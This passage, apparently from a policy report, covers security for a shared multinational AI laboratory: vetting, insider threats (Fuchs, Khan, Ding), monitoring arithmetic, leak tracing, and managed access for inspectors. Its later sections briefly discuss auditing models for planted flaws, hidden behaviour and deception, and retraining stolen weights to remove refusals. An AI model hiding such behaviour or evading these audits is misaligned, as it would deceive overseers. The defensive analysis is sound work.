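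The simplest fallback is an older model that the order doesn't cover. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available in June. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend running frontier AI locally. An encrypted copy of the newest weights in another member's country is of limited use, because American-made weights remain subject to American law there, and the June order covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Six members could still combine their key shares and run the model, but any of them with business in the United States would risk prosecution. An independently trained model would be legally safer but would probably perform worse.

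The founding agreement should also reduce the fees of members that lose access. A member that pays €100 million a year would save about €4.9 million during an 18-day suspension. The reduction wouldn't restore the member's research, but it would give the laboratory a reason to settle the matter quickly.

### What partners got from the Joint Strike Fighter and AUKUS

Defence alliances have tried to settle in advance who can access data. Eight countries joined the United States in developing the F-35 combat aircraft under the Joint Strike Fighter programme. In 2002 the State Department approved an umbrella licence that let the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, and its American suppliers share certain unclassified data with firms in partner countries. This saved them from seeking separate approval for every routine exchange.

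The export licence for the F-35 fighter didn't give partner countries the most valuable knowledge. Britain contributed about $2 billion to the aircraft's development, more than any other partner, and in 2006 threatened not to buy it unless Britain could operate and upgrade its own fleet independently. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair agreed that Britain should be able to do so. In 2009 an American programme official said that no partner would receive the software's source code. Britain could have its aircraft reprogrammed, but only in an American facility.

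The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019, days after Turkey accepted delivery of a Russian air-defence system. Turkey had helped pay for the programme and made more than 900 parts for the aircraft. Turkish staff had until the end of the month to leave. The United States went ahead even though replacing Turkey's factories cost it an estimated $500 million to $600 million. Expelling a member that contributes only methods could cost an AI laboratory even less.

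AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Since September 2024, approved organisations in the three countries have been able to exchange many defence items and technologies under the partnership without American licences. The United States kept a list of technologies excluded from this exemption.

Congress made the exemption conditional on the partners' export controls being comparable to America's. Australia therefore made it an offence to give controlled technology to many foreigners inside Australia without a permit, in effect creating its own deemed-export rule. Citizens of Britain, the United States and about two dozen other countries are exempt. These changes gave Australian laboratories easier access to American technology but made it harder for them to share some of their own work with Chinese colleagues.

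A similar deal would suit a laboratory whose members are all close allies. It would be difficult with a broader membership, because each country would have to restrict its own residents to satisfy the host. It would also take time. AUKUS needed three years to get its exemption, even though its members had shared intelligence for decades.

### Is nationality a good security test?

Citizenship provides some information about risk. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a researcher whose parents live in an authoritarian country is easier to threaten. Some countries refuse to extradite their own citizens, so a thief who goes home may never face trial. Nationality is also easier to check than loyalty because it appears on official documents.

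Citizenship is a poor guide to whether a person can be trusted with secrets. A strict citizenship rule would have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy. The same rule would have admitted Theodore Hall, who was born in New York and passed atomic bomb secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

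A calculation shows how much risk such a rule might leave. Suppose that 30 of the laboratory's 300 researchers are citizens of a hostile state, and that each is three times as likely to leak as a colleague: three in a thousand a year instead of one in a thousand. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.997<sup>30</sup> × 0.999<sup>270</sup> ≈ 0.30.

Excluding all 30 affected researchers from a laboratory of 300 would lower the chance of a leak to 24 percent. The laboratory would lose a tenth of its researchers and keep most of the risk. If those 30 were ten times as likely to leak as their colleagues, excluding them would cut the chance from 44 percent to 24 percent. Nobody has reliable figures for AI laboratories, so the case for exclusion depends on how much more likely people believe the excluded researchers are to leak.

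The loss of talent is easier to show. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, found that in 2022 about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Many have since become American citizens or residents, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer than that, but the loss would still hurt. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign staff could also exclude the people needed to fix a dangerous model.

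Excluding researchers who already know the secrets may even cause a leak. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus expected the June order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. They would take their knowledge with them. A nationality rule therefore does less harm if it applies before people join. If the rule changes later, existing staff should be able to keep working on what they already know unless there is evidence against them.

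The rule also does not control what permitted users do. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the June order did not stop an American from asking the model questions and forwarding the answers to a foreigner.

American law already contains a better test than nationality. Under one of the exemptions for foreign organisations in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on deemed re-exports, nationality alone doesn't bar an employee from access. The organisation checks whether the employee has "substantive contacts" with countries under an American arms embargo, such as regular travel, business relationships, a home there or a salary from there. A shared laboratory could use nationality to decide whose contacts to examine first, then decide access by individual vetting.

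Vetting should also cover the host country's citizens, who are foreigners to the other members, as Americans would be in a Californian data centre. They are the staff whom an export order would leave in place and whom the host could most easily order to copy the weights.

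## Reducing the risk from insiders

An insider is someone with legitimate access who passes on secrets without permission. They may do it for money, for a cause, because someone has threatened their family, or by accident, such as in conversation over dinner at a conference. A laboratory that decides access by vetting individuals has to check researchers' backgrounds before they start and monitor their conduct for as long as they work there.

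### Why experts worry most about people

The experts who advised RAND on protecting insights consistently ranked human intelligence, which means getting secrets out of people, as the top threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count seven such techniques, including bribery, extortion, seduction, getting a spy hired, and questioning people who have left.

The seventh, elicitation, may be the hardest to notice. A friendly stranger at a conference deliberately misstates a detail of a training method, and a researcher corrects him. She has leaked a secret, but no software could have recorded it and she may never realise. AI researchers are easy targets because their culture values openness and a technical question from a fellow specialist sounds normal.

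The ranking reflects participants' judgement rather than a count of incidents. Three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence, which may have raised it slightly. When Gekker and colleagues asked a different group about AI security as a whole, the group named vetting staff for sensitive AI work as a priority, but not among the ten most important. The two results are compatible because people can reveal methods in conversation, but not weights.

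### From hiring to departure

RAND's first insight level adds no personnel measures. The others add them as follows, and each level keeps those of the levels below it.

| Level | Hiring and training | At work | Travel and private life | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Training in security and in what not to reveal | Protected channel for whistleblowers | – | Set exit procedure |
| ISL3 | Screening of new staff | Software that looks for unusual behaviour, spot checks | – | Stricter exit procedure |
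| ISL4 | – | Closer surveillance, compulsory holidays, job rotation, checks on people leaving secure areas | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, review of publications and social media | – |
| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent | No remote work | Tighter travel limits, possibly housing on site | – |

Suppose a Korean institute wants to lend a researcher to the laboratory for three years. Screeners would confirm her identity, degrees and past employers, and ask about her debts and business interests. This catches people who lie about their past, but it can't predict who will accept a bribe two years later. A government clearance is more thorough. It includes interviews with friends and former colleagues, and takes months.

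Researchers' training should include practice conversations, because people who know about elicitation, the use of casual conversation to draw out sensitive information, may still not recognise it when it happens at a bar. Researchers also need to know whom to tell if they let something slip. If they expect a report to end their careers, they are likely to keep quiet, and the laboratory will lose its chance to limit the damage.

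Once an employee starts work, monitoring software records her usual activity and raises an alert when it changes, for example when someone who opens 20 files a day opens 600. At level 4, she would also have to take holidays while someone else did her job. Banks have long used this rule because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to surface when the fraudster is away. In a laboratory, it might expose an administrator who approves his own file transfers.

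The rules on travel and relationships need rewriting for a shared organisation. A company in California can ask staff to report foreign trips and foreign contacts, but under the same rules a Korean researcher at a shared organisation would have to report every visit to her parents and most of her colleagues. It would be more useful to require all staff to report job offers, outside income, stakes in companies and anyone who takes an unusual interest in their work. Staff could carry a blank laptop on every trip, including trips home.

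Some members' laws also limit what the laboratory may monitor. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his private messages, partly because its courts hadn't established whether the employer had warned him beforehand. The laboratory should therefore tell staff in writing what it monitors and have them sign the notice before they start work.

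When a seconded researcher leaves, the laboratory closes her accounts, collects her devices, reminds her of her obligations and checks what she copied. She then returns to an employer that may compete with the other members. Unlike a company whose engineer is leaving, the laboratory already knows where she is going, but it can do little except keep a good record of what she had access to.

### Klaus Fuchs: a clearance taken on trust

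Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. A year later the German consul in Bristol told the local police about his politics. MI5, the British security service, had the report but gave it little weight because it came from the Nazi authorities.

Klaus Fuchs joined the British atomic project in Birmingham in May 1941. Rudolf Peierls, who hired him, later gave the impression that Fuchs had received full clearance first. *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on the historical research blog Coldspur, cites correspondence in which Peierls admitted that he had to wait for it. The process took months, and some MI5 staff were later horrified at how carelessly the ministries had acted. Fuchs was in contact with Soviet intelligence before the end of 1941.

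At the end of 1943, Fuchs went to the United States with a group of British scientists. The Americans had good reason to want them, since the British had started out ahead in nuclear work, as the historian David Kaiser explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The British Mission*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted the scientists and did not investigate them himself. An MI5 officer thought Fuchs "rather safer in America" because he would find it hard to meet communists there. British officials also decided not to tell the Americans much about his background.

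From August 1944 Fuchs worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, on the implosion that sets off a plutonium bomb. He gave a courier a detailed description of the weapon in June 1945. After the war he ran theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. In 1946 another MI5 officer, Michael Serpell, argued that Fuchs's quiet political behaviour was no reassurance, but his colleagues ignored him. American codebreakers exposed Fuchs by decrypting old Soviet messages. He confessed in January 1950 and served nine years of a 14-year sentence. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the one he had described, and historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

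So Britain had the doubts and the United States had the secrets. Each could assume that the other had dealt with the problem.

### A. Q. Khan: the subcontractor's translator

Urenco, founded by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany in 1970, enriches uranium in centrifuges, which can also make material for bombs. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did work for Urenco's Dutch partner. He never worked for Urenco itself, and the Dutch authorities cleared him only for less sensitive material.

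Nobody enforced the limit. Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo soon after he started, and in the autumn of 1974 he spent 16 days there translating secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch. The project needed a translator, and he knew both languages and the engineering. He was also helpful and well liked.

Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO who was friendly with Khan, saw centrifuge drawings in Khan's home. Veerman later said he had warned the firm and that his superiors told him to keep quiet. In October 1975, after Khan had asked suspicious questions at a trade fair, FDO moved him to less sensitive work. Khan left for Pakistan that December, supposedly on holiday, and did not return. He kept writing to former colleagues for technical help.

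By then, both the Dutch security service and the CIA knew about Khan. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the Americans had asked the Dutch to leave Khan free so that they could follow him. This is one politician's recollection 30 years later, but it would explain why nobody arrested Khan even though several authorities suspected him.

Khan later ran Pakistan's enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983, a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for trying to obtain secrets through those letters, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons.

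### Linwei Ding: 19 months of uploads

Ding's case is the closest to what an AI laboratory would face. Google hired him in 2019 to write software that helps chips run AI workloads efficiently, and his job entitled him to read about the hardware and software behind Google's AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google restricted these secrets to staff who needed them, logged file transfers, limited network access from China and compared badge times with login locations. These measures cover much of what RAND recommends up to level 3.

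On 21 May 2022, Ding began copying text from internal files into Apple Notes on his company laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The copies no longer looked like the originals, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He continued until the following spring.

The first indictment of the former Google engineer mentioned more than 500 files. By the hearings after his trial, the government had counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, the networking cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, but none of the charges concerned model weights.

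Many warning signs appeared outside Google's network. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent five months in China from that October and helped Rongshu raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. That November he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document stating that they only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. He did not tell Google about either firm. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at the office while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work.

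Google noticed a new upload on 2 December 2023 and questioned the engineer six days later. He said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about the earlier files. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which means he did so after signing the statement. On about 29 December, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Its staff searched his full network history only after that, and found the older uploads 19 months after the first one.

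A routine exit check could easily have missed Ding's main series of uploads too. That series ended almost eight months before he resigned, so a review of his last 90 days would have found only the December files. When someone leaves, a laboratory should review their activity over the whole period in which they had access.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for every category of secret. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August and upheld the rest. To commit economic espionage, a person must intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft will do so. Chhabria found only that Ding had later "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government",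 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, about 13 months of the salary Rongshu had offered him (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the United States also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

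A laboratory can't count on sentences like this one to deter people. It should worry more about the judge's finding that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. If a disorganised thief could go unnoticed for so long at one of the world's richest technology companies, a careful one backed by an intelligence service might never appear in the records.

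### What a shared body should do differently

Three famous failures are a biased sample, because people don't write books about spies deterred by routine procedures. But a shared laboratory could easily fail in the same ways.

Fuchs's case is a reason not to accept a clearance on another member's word. The lending member should send a record of what it checked, when, and which doubts remain, and a joint panel should decide on the clearance. Governments will often refuse to share intelligence files, even with allies. They could at least agree to say, without giving reasons, when one of their own nominees is unsuitable for the most secret work. Members would have little motive to abuse this power, because it would restrict only their own people.

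This wouldn't help if the member itself sent the spy, so the laboratory also needs compartments and some checks of its own. It should repeat the vetting whenever someone moves to more sensitive work. Fuchs went from Birmingham to Los Alamos and then to Harwell, and each time his previous post made him look safer than he was.

A. Q. Khan got access to centrifuge designs while working for a supplier. Every company with access to a laboratory's secrets should therefore follow the laboratory's personnel rules, and the laboratory should check visitors against its own access list rather than the supplier's. The work itself creates pressure to make exceptions. Khan saw the designs because someone had to translate them, and a modern laboratory might face the same pressure when a chip maker's engineer is the only person who can fix a failing cluster. The laboratory should escort her and remove the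 weights from the machine before she starts work.

Suspicions about Khan were scattered among his colleague Veerman, his employer, the Dutch authorities and the CIA. One office in the laboratory should receive every concern about staff, whoever raises it, and have to record a decision within a fixed time, perhaps ten days. At least two member organisations should share control of the office so that the host can't abuse it. Staff like Veerman need to be able to report to it directly, because their own manager may want the matter dropped.

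The founding agreement should also cover requests like the one the CIA allegedly made. An intelligence service may prefer to watch a suspect and identify his contacts, but the laboratory loses secrets every day he stays. A reasonable compromise would require a member to warn the head of this office, who could quietly move the suspect to harmless work without telling him why.

But a single office is not enough. Google was one company with one security team, and it had the upload logs all along, but it had no reason to read them until it heard about Beijing.

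### When almost every alarm is false

A 2003 study of polygraphs, or lie detectors, by the US National Academies clearly illustrates the problem with simply setting Google's software to raise more alarms. The study's committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies, and a test rather more accurate than the evidence for polygraph screening supported.

| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
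|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To spare innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, 1,606 people fail and eight of them are spies, or about one in 200. The test is of some use, since a person who fails is five times as likely to be a spy as the average employee. But spies are so rare that a person who fails is still very unlikely to be one. The second setting produces a manageable list of 41 names, but eight of the ten spies pass the test and carry on.

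A laboratory with 300 researchers and one insider would get similar results. The strict setting would flag about 48 innocent people and have an 80 percent chance of flagging the insider.

Monitoring software faces the same arithmetic every day. Suppose it wrongly flags each researcher on only one working day in a thousand. With 300 researchers and 220 working days, it would raise

300 × 220 × 0.001 = 66

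false alarms a year. If the researchers also run 6,000 AI agents around the clock, and the software is as accurate about those, it would raise six more false alarms every day. Reviewers who have dismissed 2,000 alarms in a row will probably dismiss the next one, even if it is real.

Combining independent warning signs helps much more than making one of them more sensitive. Suppose unusual uploads show up for 80 percent of insiders and 2 percent of innocent staff, and an undeclared outside company for 50 percent of insiders and 1 percent of innocent staff. Among 300 researchers with one insider, the first sign alone would flag about six innocent people, so a flagged person would have roughly a 12 percent chance of being the insider. Someone who showed both signs would have an 87 percent chance, provided the two are unrelated among innocent staff, but only 40 percent of insiders would show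 both. Google's logs recorded Ding's unusual uploads, but Google had no way to see that he had an undeclared outside company. This is a strong argument for requiring staff to declare outside interests and for occasionally checking company registers.

An alert based on a single warning sign should lead only to a discreet check of the files. Suspending someone should require a second piece of evidence and the agreement of a reviewer from another member organisation. The laboratory should also delete records of false alarms after a while, because otherwise someone who has triggered three will start to look guilty.

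The laboratory should prevent theft where it can, rather than rely on predicting which employees will steal. A rule that blocks all uploads to personal accounts applies to everyone, so it doesn't single anyone out as a suspect. RAND's level 3 also restricts copying between programs and tags files so that the system can limit where their contents go. Those controls would have made it harder for Ding to copy material out through Apple Notes, though he could still have photographed the screen.

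### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Security programmes that look for spies from one country tend to produce suspects from that country. In the late 1990s American investigators believed that China had obtained the design of a nuclear warhead, and they concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American at Los Alamos. Examiners decided that he had passed a polygraph test in December 1998, but the FBI later disagreed.

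Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling secrets but never with giving them to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, the government dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised to him in court. Asian American academic groups called for a boycott of the national laboratories.

Lee had broken important rules, however, by copying a large collection of nuclear weapons codes to an unsecured network and portable tapes, some of which investigators never found. His treatment was unfair compared with that of John Deutch, a former CIA director who had kept secret files on unsecured computers at home. Deutch lost his security clearances, but President Clinton pardoned him before prosecutors filed any charge.

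The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, repeated the problem on a larger scale. *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft. Many of the academics were accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts, and several of those prosecutions failed. Matthew Olsen, the official who closed the programme, said he had seen no sign that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that the programme had created a harmful perception that they did.

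The perception alone did harm. Yu Xie of Princeton University and colleagues analysed a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent. Some 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. A group that campaigns for Asian American scholars ran the survey, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Even half those figures would be alarming for a laboratory that has to recruit from the same small pool of talent.

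Ding's case raised the issue again, although he did steal trade secrets. In April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the espionage case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's separate claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

The best reply to this objection is to base the rules on access and apply them uniformly. Everyone who can read the most valuable methods, wherever they come from, would declare outside income, accept monitoring and report approaches from strangers. Those who can't read them would face much lighter rules. In the cases above, this would have worked at least as well as rules based on nationality. Fuchs was a British citizen by the time he reached Los Alamos, and the useful warning was in his file. Khan's nationality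 might have attracted attention, but enforcing the limit on his clearance would have kept him away from the designs without anyone having to guess his loyalties.

Some security officers would object that this ignores how much more easily some states can threaten a researcher's family. The laboratory can account for this by asking everyone with the same access whether anyone could put pressure on their relatives. This will still burden foreign-born staff more, so the laboratory should try to offset it with help, such as a confidential contact for people whose families receive threats.

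Members should also check whether the rules are applied equally in practice. Once a year the security office could report how many alerts it received for each nationality and how many led to an interview or a suspension. If reviewers interview one in five Chinese researchers after an alert but only one in 20 Canadians, somebody should have to explain the difference.

### Tracing a leak

When a secret leaks, investigators usually have a long list of people who knew it. Document fingerprinting can shorten the list by making each reader's copy slightly different. RAND's scale introduces watermarks at level 3 and fingerprinting at level 4.

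The differences between copies can be tiny. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by sending everyone the same email but varying whether one or two spaces followed each sentence. Each choice between two versions doubles the number of distinct copies, so nine choices give 2<sup>9</sup> = 512, enough to give each of 300 researchers a different copy. If a leaked extract contains only five of the nine choices, it will match the copies of about nine researchers. The laboratory should therefore repeat the pattern throughout a long document.

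Two people can compare their copies to find where the fingerprints differ, and anyone can remove the fingerprints entirely by rewriting the text in their own words. A match is a reason to investigate the recipient of the leaked copy, but it doesn't prove that she leaked it, because a colleague may have photographed it on her desk or an intruder may have used her account.

In a canary trap, the laboratory gives each person or group a different false detail and waits to see which one turns up outside. For example, it could tell each of six members a different start date for the next training run. If a newspaper or a rival mentions 14 March, the leak probably came from the member that was told 14 March. The trap can work even if someone rewords the leaked information, because the detail itself is different for each recipient.

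Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include canary traps at level 4. A shared laboratory should use them sparingly, and never in technical material. A false setting in a training recipe could waste weeks of work, and members who discovered it would doubt the laboratory's other documents. Members should agree in advance that the security office may plant false administrative details, and that staff from at least two members must approve each one.

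The doubt can affect the thief as well. In 1941, reports of British and American atomic research reached Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police. Cook recounts in *Radioactive Leak* that Beria suspected a trick to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. The reports were genuine, and Fuchs was about to supply many more.

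## Letting inspectors and outside researchers check without exposing secrets

Many people outside a shared laboratory have good reasons to see its secrets. Regulators want to know whether the newest model is dangerous, members want proof that the host runs only the code they approved, and safety researchers want to look for hidden behaviour. If the laboratory refuses them all, everyone has to take its word, but letting them all in would soon leave its access lists doing little to protect its secrets. Arms-control inspectors faced the same problem decades ago and developed managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that let an inspector check a fact without seeing unrelated secrets.

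Outside researchers add risk even when they are careful. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier AI models, handles secrets from several competing companies. METR (2026) says it protects them by sorting information into six levels, giving each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and rehearsing awkward questions with new staff. It also warns new staff against confirming that they have no access to something, because a listener could then work out by elimination what they do have access to.

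In March 2026 someone stole a METR key for public models and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems, and around the same time a bug exposed some output from restricted models, as METR (2026) reported in August. METR found no sign that anyone had taken that output. But an evaluator with five clients will attract some of each client's attackers, so a shared laboratory should check an evaluator's security before handing anything over.

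### What each kind of access can show

An evaluator should get as much access as her question requires and no more.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | A question it can answer | What may leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send text and read the answers | Does the model refuse dangerous requests? | Abilities, through distillation |
| Queries with safeguards off and reasoning visible | See what the model can do when nothing holds it back | Could it help an amateur to attack a power grid? | Unreleased abilities, and reasoning that a rival could train on |
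| Fine-tuning and internal measurements | Retrain the model and study its internals through approved programs | What could a thief turn it into? | Clues to the model's design |
| Full weights | Run any analysis | Did someone plant a hidden flaw during training? | The whole file |
| Records and staff | Read internal reports and interview researchers | Did the laboratory follow its own safety rules? | Methods and plans |

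The last row is separate from the others because someone can have the full weights without being able to tell whether managers ignored a warning, or read every internal memo without ever having used the model.

When METR (2026) checked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it could query the model for ten business days and see its reasoning. It relied more on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. That was enough for a preliminary view of how well the model could do AI research, but METR had to accept most of the figures without verifying them.

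In an opinion piece, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue that queries alone can't support a good audit. Testers who see only the answers have to guess which inputs might make the model misbehave. With access to gradients, which measure how small changes would affect the model's output, they can search for those inputs systematically. Queries also can't show what a thief could do with the weights, because a thief could retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

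### Entering the centrifuge halls

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations could make material for bombs if its pipes were rearranged. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to be able to rule this out. But the IAEA recruits from many countries, and Khan had copied centrifuge designs from the same industry only a few years earlier. In the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from 1980 to 1983, the six countries that had or were developing centrifuge technology worked out a solution with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. The six were the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia.

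They considered keeping inspectors outside the halls and relying on measurements of the uranium that went in and out. In the end they agreed to admit them at short notice:

1. The inspectors ask to enter a centrifuge hall without having announced it beforehand.
2. The operator has two hours to let them in. That is enough time to cover sensitive equipment, but not to put rearranged pipes back.
3. Staff escort the inspectors along an agreed route.
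4. The inspectors look for new pipes, valves or connections, check seals, and may measure radiation to estimate how enriched the uranium is.
5. If something has changed, they ask for an explanation and further measurements.

The inspectors can find the evidence they want in the pipework, so they never need to look inside a centrifuge. Much of the project's success came from finding a question they could answer without access to the secret.

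The project expected between four and 12 of these visits a year at a typical plant. If an operator spent 30 days making bomb material, 12 visits on random days would have a 64 percent chance of catching it (1 − (335/365)<sup>12</sup>), and four visits would have a 29 percent chance. Inspectors also keep accounts of the uranium, so they don't rely only on the visits.

Each state settles the details with the IAEA. If they disagree, the IAEA's Board of Governors can demand urgent access, and most other disputes can go to three arbitrators. In practice, they usually negotiate. Brazil, for example, hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels. In late 2004, after months of argument, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors examine the pipes while much of the machinery stayed hidden.

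There is no public case of an inspector passing on centrifuge designs from one of these visits, which is encouraging, though such a leak could easily go unnoticed. The visits cover only plants that a state has declared. Iran had not declared its enrichment plant at Natanz, which an opposition group revealed in 2002. An AI inspector would likewise miss a copy of the weights that the host kept somewhere else.

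### Managed access in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a much wider range of sites, many of them commercial factories with trade secrets. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let the inspectors pick only some of the rooms to enter. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

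It can also limit what the instruments reveal. The inspectors' chemical analyser has a blinded mode, which compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and shows only the matches. A company's new pesticide isn't in the library, so the analyser doesn't show it.

The convention's confidentiality annex bars inspectors from recording anything unrelated to their task. Each signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. The director-general investigates suspected breaches and can waive an offender's immunity. A commission drawn from the member states handles confidentiality disputes between a state and the OPCW, although there is no public record of it having to settle one. The annex also frees the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff. A shared laboratory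 shouldn't copy that rule, because a member whose method leaked through an inspector could claim compensation only from the inspector.

The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections of chemical companies, but no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the most elaborate part of the system has been tested only in exercises. The timetable would also be far too slow for AI. A state can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, and a host could delete a terabyte of weights in far less time. An AI laboratory needs to keep tamper-resistant records from the start, so that inspectors can check what happened before they arrived.

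Inspectorates are also targets. In April 2018, Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. But the organisation's most damaging known breach came from inside. In 2019, documents leaked from its investigation of a chlorine attack at Douma in Syria, and former inspectors accused it of suppressing evidence. Independent investigators concluded that two of them had broken their confidentiality obligations. The director-general denied that they were whistleblowers, and a later OPCW team attributed the attack to the Syrian air force. Whoever was right about Douma, better rules for publishing dissenting views might have prevented some of the damage.

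### The IAEA's rules on information

IAEA staff may not reveal industrial secrets they learn at work, and within the agency only those who need inspection data for their duties should receive it. The agency can publish summaries of this data only if its board decides to and the states concerned agree. A state may also insist that inspectors read its most sensitive design documents on its own premises. The documents stay there but must remain available in case the inspectors want to read them again.

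A state can refuse a particular inspector. This is reasonable if the inspector recently worked for a competitor, but the right to refuse is easy to abuse. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced enrichment inspectors. A shared laboratory could give each member a fixed number of refusals a year, perhaps two, and require members to justify any further refusals to the others.

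The IAEA has at times failed to keep its information secret. In May 2025 it reported that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, so a state under investigation could see what its investigators knew. An AI evaluator's notes could be just as useful to the laboratory it is checking, for example by showing which tests to train a model for, so the evaluator needs to protect them from the laboratory.

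### A procedure for AI

Suppose a government safety institute wants to know what a thief could do with a shared laboratory's newest model. In particular, it wants to know whether cheap retraining would remove the model's refusal to help with cyberattacks. The inspection could proceed as follows:

1. The institute and the laboratory agree on the question in writing. "Is the model safe?" is too vague. "Can retraining that costs less than $10,000 raise the model's score on this test above 50 percent?" has an answer. They also agree on the access it requires and name someone to settle disputes.
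2. The laboratory prepares a room and a machine. It removes unrelated files and notes, and both sides compare the cryptographic hash of the weights with that of the model in daily use, so that the laboratory can't substitute a tamer version.
3. Specialists from each side screen the other's tools. The laboratory checks that the test software doesn't copy weights, and the institute checks that the machine doesn't record its test questions.
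4. A member of staff from somewhere other than the host supervises the work. She may stop the evaluator from copying restricted material but may not steer the tests, and she logs every refusal.
5. The laboratory has five working days to mark secrets in the report. It can remove a technical detail but can't change a conclusion, and the institute may tell readers that something is missing and whether it mattered.

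The last step is there to catch insights rather than weights, since even a short report has room for a valuable method.

Checking the inspection tools is the hardest step, because each side may suspect the other of tampering. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on a detector that would check whether a sealed container held weapons plutonium above an agreed mass. It would show only a green or red light, so inspectors could not learn the shape of the bomb part inside. The host worried that the device might secretly record more than that, and the inspectors worried that the host had rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several devices, use one chosen at random, and take another apart to check it. Nobody has used such a detector in routine inspections.

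Scher and Thiergart consider a digital equivalent for two states that want to test each other's models. Confidential computing could ensure that only code approved by both states runs. They warn that current chips are weak against attacks by states, and that the approach is limited because evaluators don't yet know how to measure many of the properties that matter. Someone looking for deception in a language model may not know what a violation looks like, as an inspector comparing pipes with a drawing would.

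### A secure room or a remote connection

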